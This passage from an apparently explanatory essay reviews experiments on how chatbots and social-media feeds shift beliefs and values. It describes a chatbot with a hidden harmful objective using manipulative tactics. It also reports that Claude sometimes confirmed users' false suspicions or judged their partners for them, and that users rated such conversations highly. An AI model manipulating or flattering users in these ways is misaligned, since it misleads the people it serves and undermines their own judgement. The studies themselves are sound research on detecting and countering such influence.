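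In the policy and health studies, participants in India were more willing than those in the UK and the United States to commit themselves or their money, although fewer of them had strengthened their original view. Here too, action and opinion didn't change together.

The finance studies are the most informative about the two routes because the researchers asked participants which division of the money would earn the most over five years. This fixed the goal, so someone who moved money to the risky fund had probably changed her mind about how the funds would perform. Participants judging the supplement also had to weigh falling asleep quickly against a groggy morning, and those judging the policy had to weigh catching criminals against privacy. The model had its largest advantage over the cards in the finance studies, where only beliefs were in question. That fits the view that these systems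 work mainly by changing beliefs, although the domains differed in too many other ways for this to be a proper test.

### Telling the user about the hidden aim

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective for advice. For some of them, the screen labelled the chatbot's manipulative tactics as they appeared, explained them, and revealed the incentive behind them. These participants' beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people who saw no labels.

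So most of this chatbot's influence depended on people not recognising what it was doing, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account of manipulation would predict. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of naming a tactic from the effect of revealing the hidden aim. Customers who learn that a salesman earns a commission will sensibly discount even his good arguments. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that badly judged warnings can make people distrust accurate advice, so a smaller shift isn't always an improvement.

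### Feeds that run for weeks

Every day, social-media feeds reach people who never asked for an argument. Two recent randomised studies changed what users of X saw. In one, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Some users saw fewer posts expressing hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic measures, and others saw more. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder.

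Feelings towards other people are closer to final preferences than an opinion about a tax is, but they can still depend on beliefs. For example, a user who sees fewer furious posts may conclude that the other side is less hateful than she thought. The study didn't follow people long enough to show whether the change lasted.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, reports a seven-week experiment in 2023 with nearly 5,000 active American users. The researchers randomly assigned them to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative opinions on several topics, including which policies mattered most, the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine. Their party loyalties and feelings about the other party didn't change detectably.

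Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm having led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Lasting effects like this may also help to explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no significant effect on polarisation when it took users off the algorithmic feed for three months.

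Of the outcomes here, a person's ranking of which policies matter most is the closest to a weight such as the commuter's *w*. But someone who reads about crime every day may rank it higher because she thinks there is more of it, or just because it is on her mind when she takes the survey.

### Looking for distortion in ordinary conversations

Experiments on chatbots mostly give the model a position to argue for. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), looked for unintended influence in about 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Sharma and other members of the team worked at Anthropic, and they used an automated system to classify the conversations without people reading them. They looked for three kinds of potential harm:

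- Distorted beliefs about reality, as when Claude confirms a user's suspicion that people are persecuting her. The severe form appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations.
- Distorted value judgements, as when Claude declares a user's partner toxic and she accepts this in place of her own judgement. The severe form appeared in about 1 in 2,100.
- Distorted actions, as when Claude writes a message to that partner and the user sends it word for word. The severe form appeared in about 1 in 6,000.

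Even at these low rates, a service with millions of conversations a day would produce hundreds or thousands of severe cases. Milder forms were much more common, and all of them were more frequent in conversations about relationships and other personal matters.

The second category is the only measure in these studies that is directly about values. But the researchers measured the potential for distortion, and usually couldn't see what a user thought or did afterwards. They also had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell whether someone who asked Claude if her partner was toxic would have reached the same verdict with a friend, or alone. The rates therefore measure how often the conditions for harm arose, not how often Claude changed anyone's values.

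Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion, so training a system on user ratings would reward it for such conversations. Users who seemed to have acted on a distorted value judgement gave lower ratings than usual, and some expressed regret. Users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it kept giving high ratings, presumably because they still believed it.

### An experiment that would tell belief from value

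To test whether a chatbot can change values, researchers could first teach commuters the correct travel times and emissions for the car, the bus and the train, and check that they have learned them. Half the commuters would then talk to a chatbot that argues for the bus using only those facts, and the other half would talk to one about cooking. Afterwards, the researchers would ask everyone about the facts again and offer them several choices between saving time and reducing emissions. If both groups hold the same beliefs about travel and the damage carbon does, but the first group will give up more minutes to avoid each kilogram of carbon, the conversation has probably changed how much they care about that damage.

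In a second comparison, another group could hear new claims about the bus, some of them false, and learn a week later which ones were wrong. If their support for the bus then returns to its earlier level, the change depended on the false claims. If they accept the correction and still prefer the bus, the conversation did more than misinform them. The conspiracy experiment with corrections already did part of this, but it measured only beliefs.

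A study of a single conversation would still miss slow changes in values. To detect these changes, researchers would have to assign people to different assistants or feeds for many months, repeat the questions about trade-offs, and ask them again some time after the assignment ended. They would also need to ask at the start how participants want their values to change, since some people will have chosen an assistant for that reason. The seven-week study of X comes closest in length, but it measured political opinions rather than what people would give up for the things they care about.
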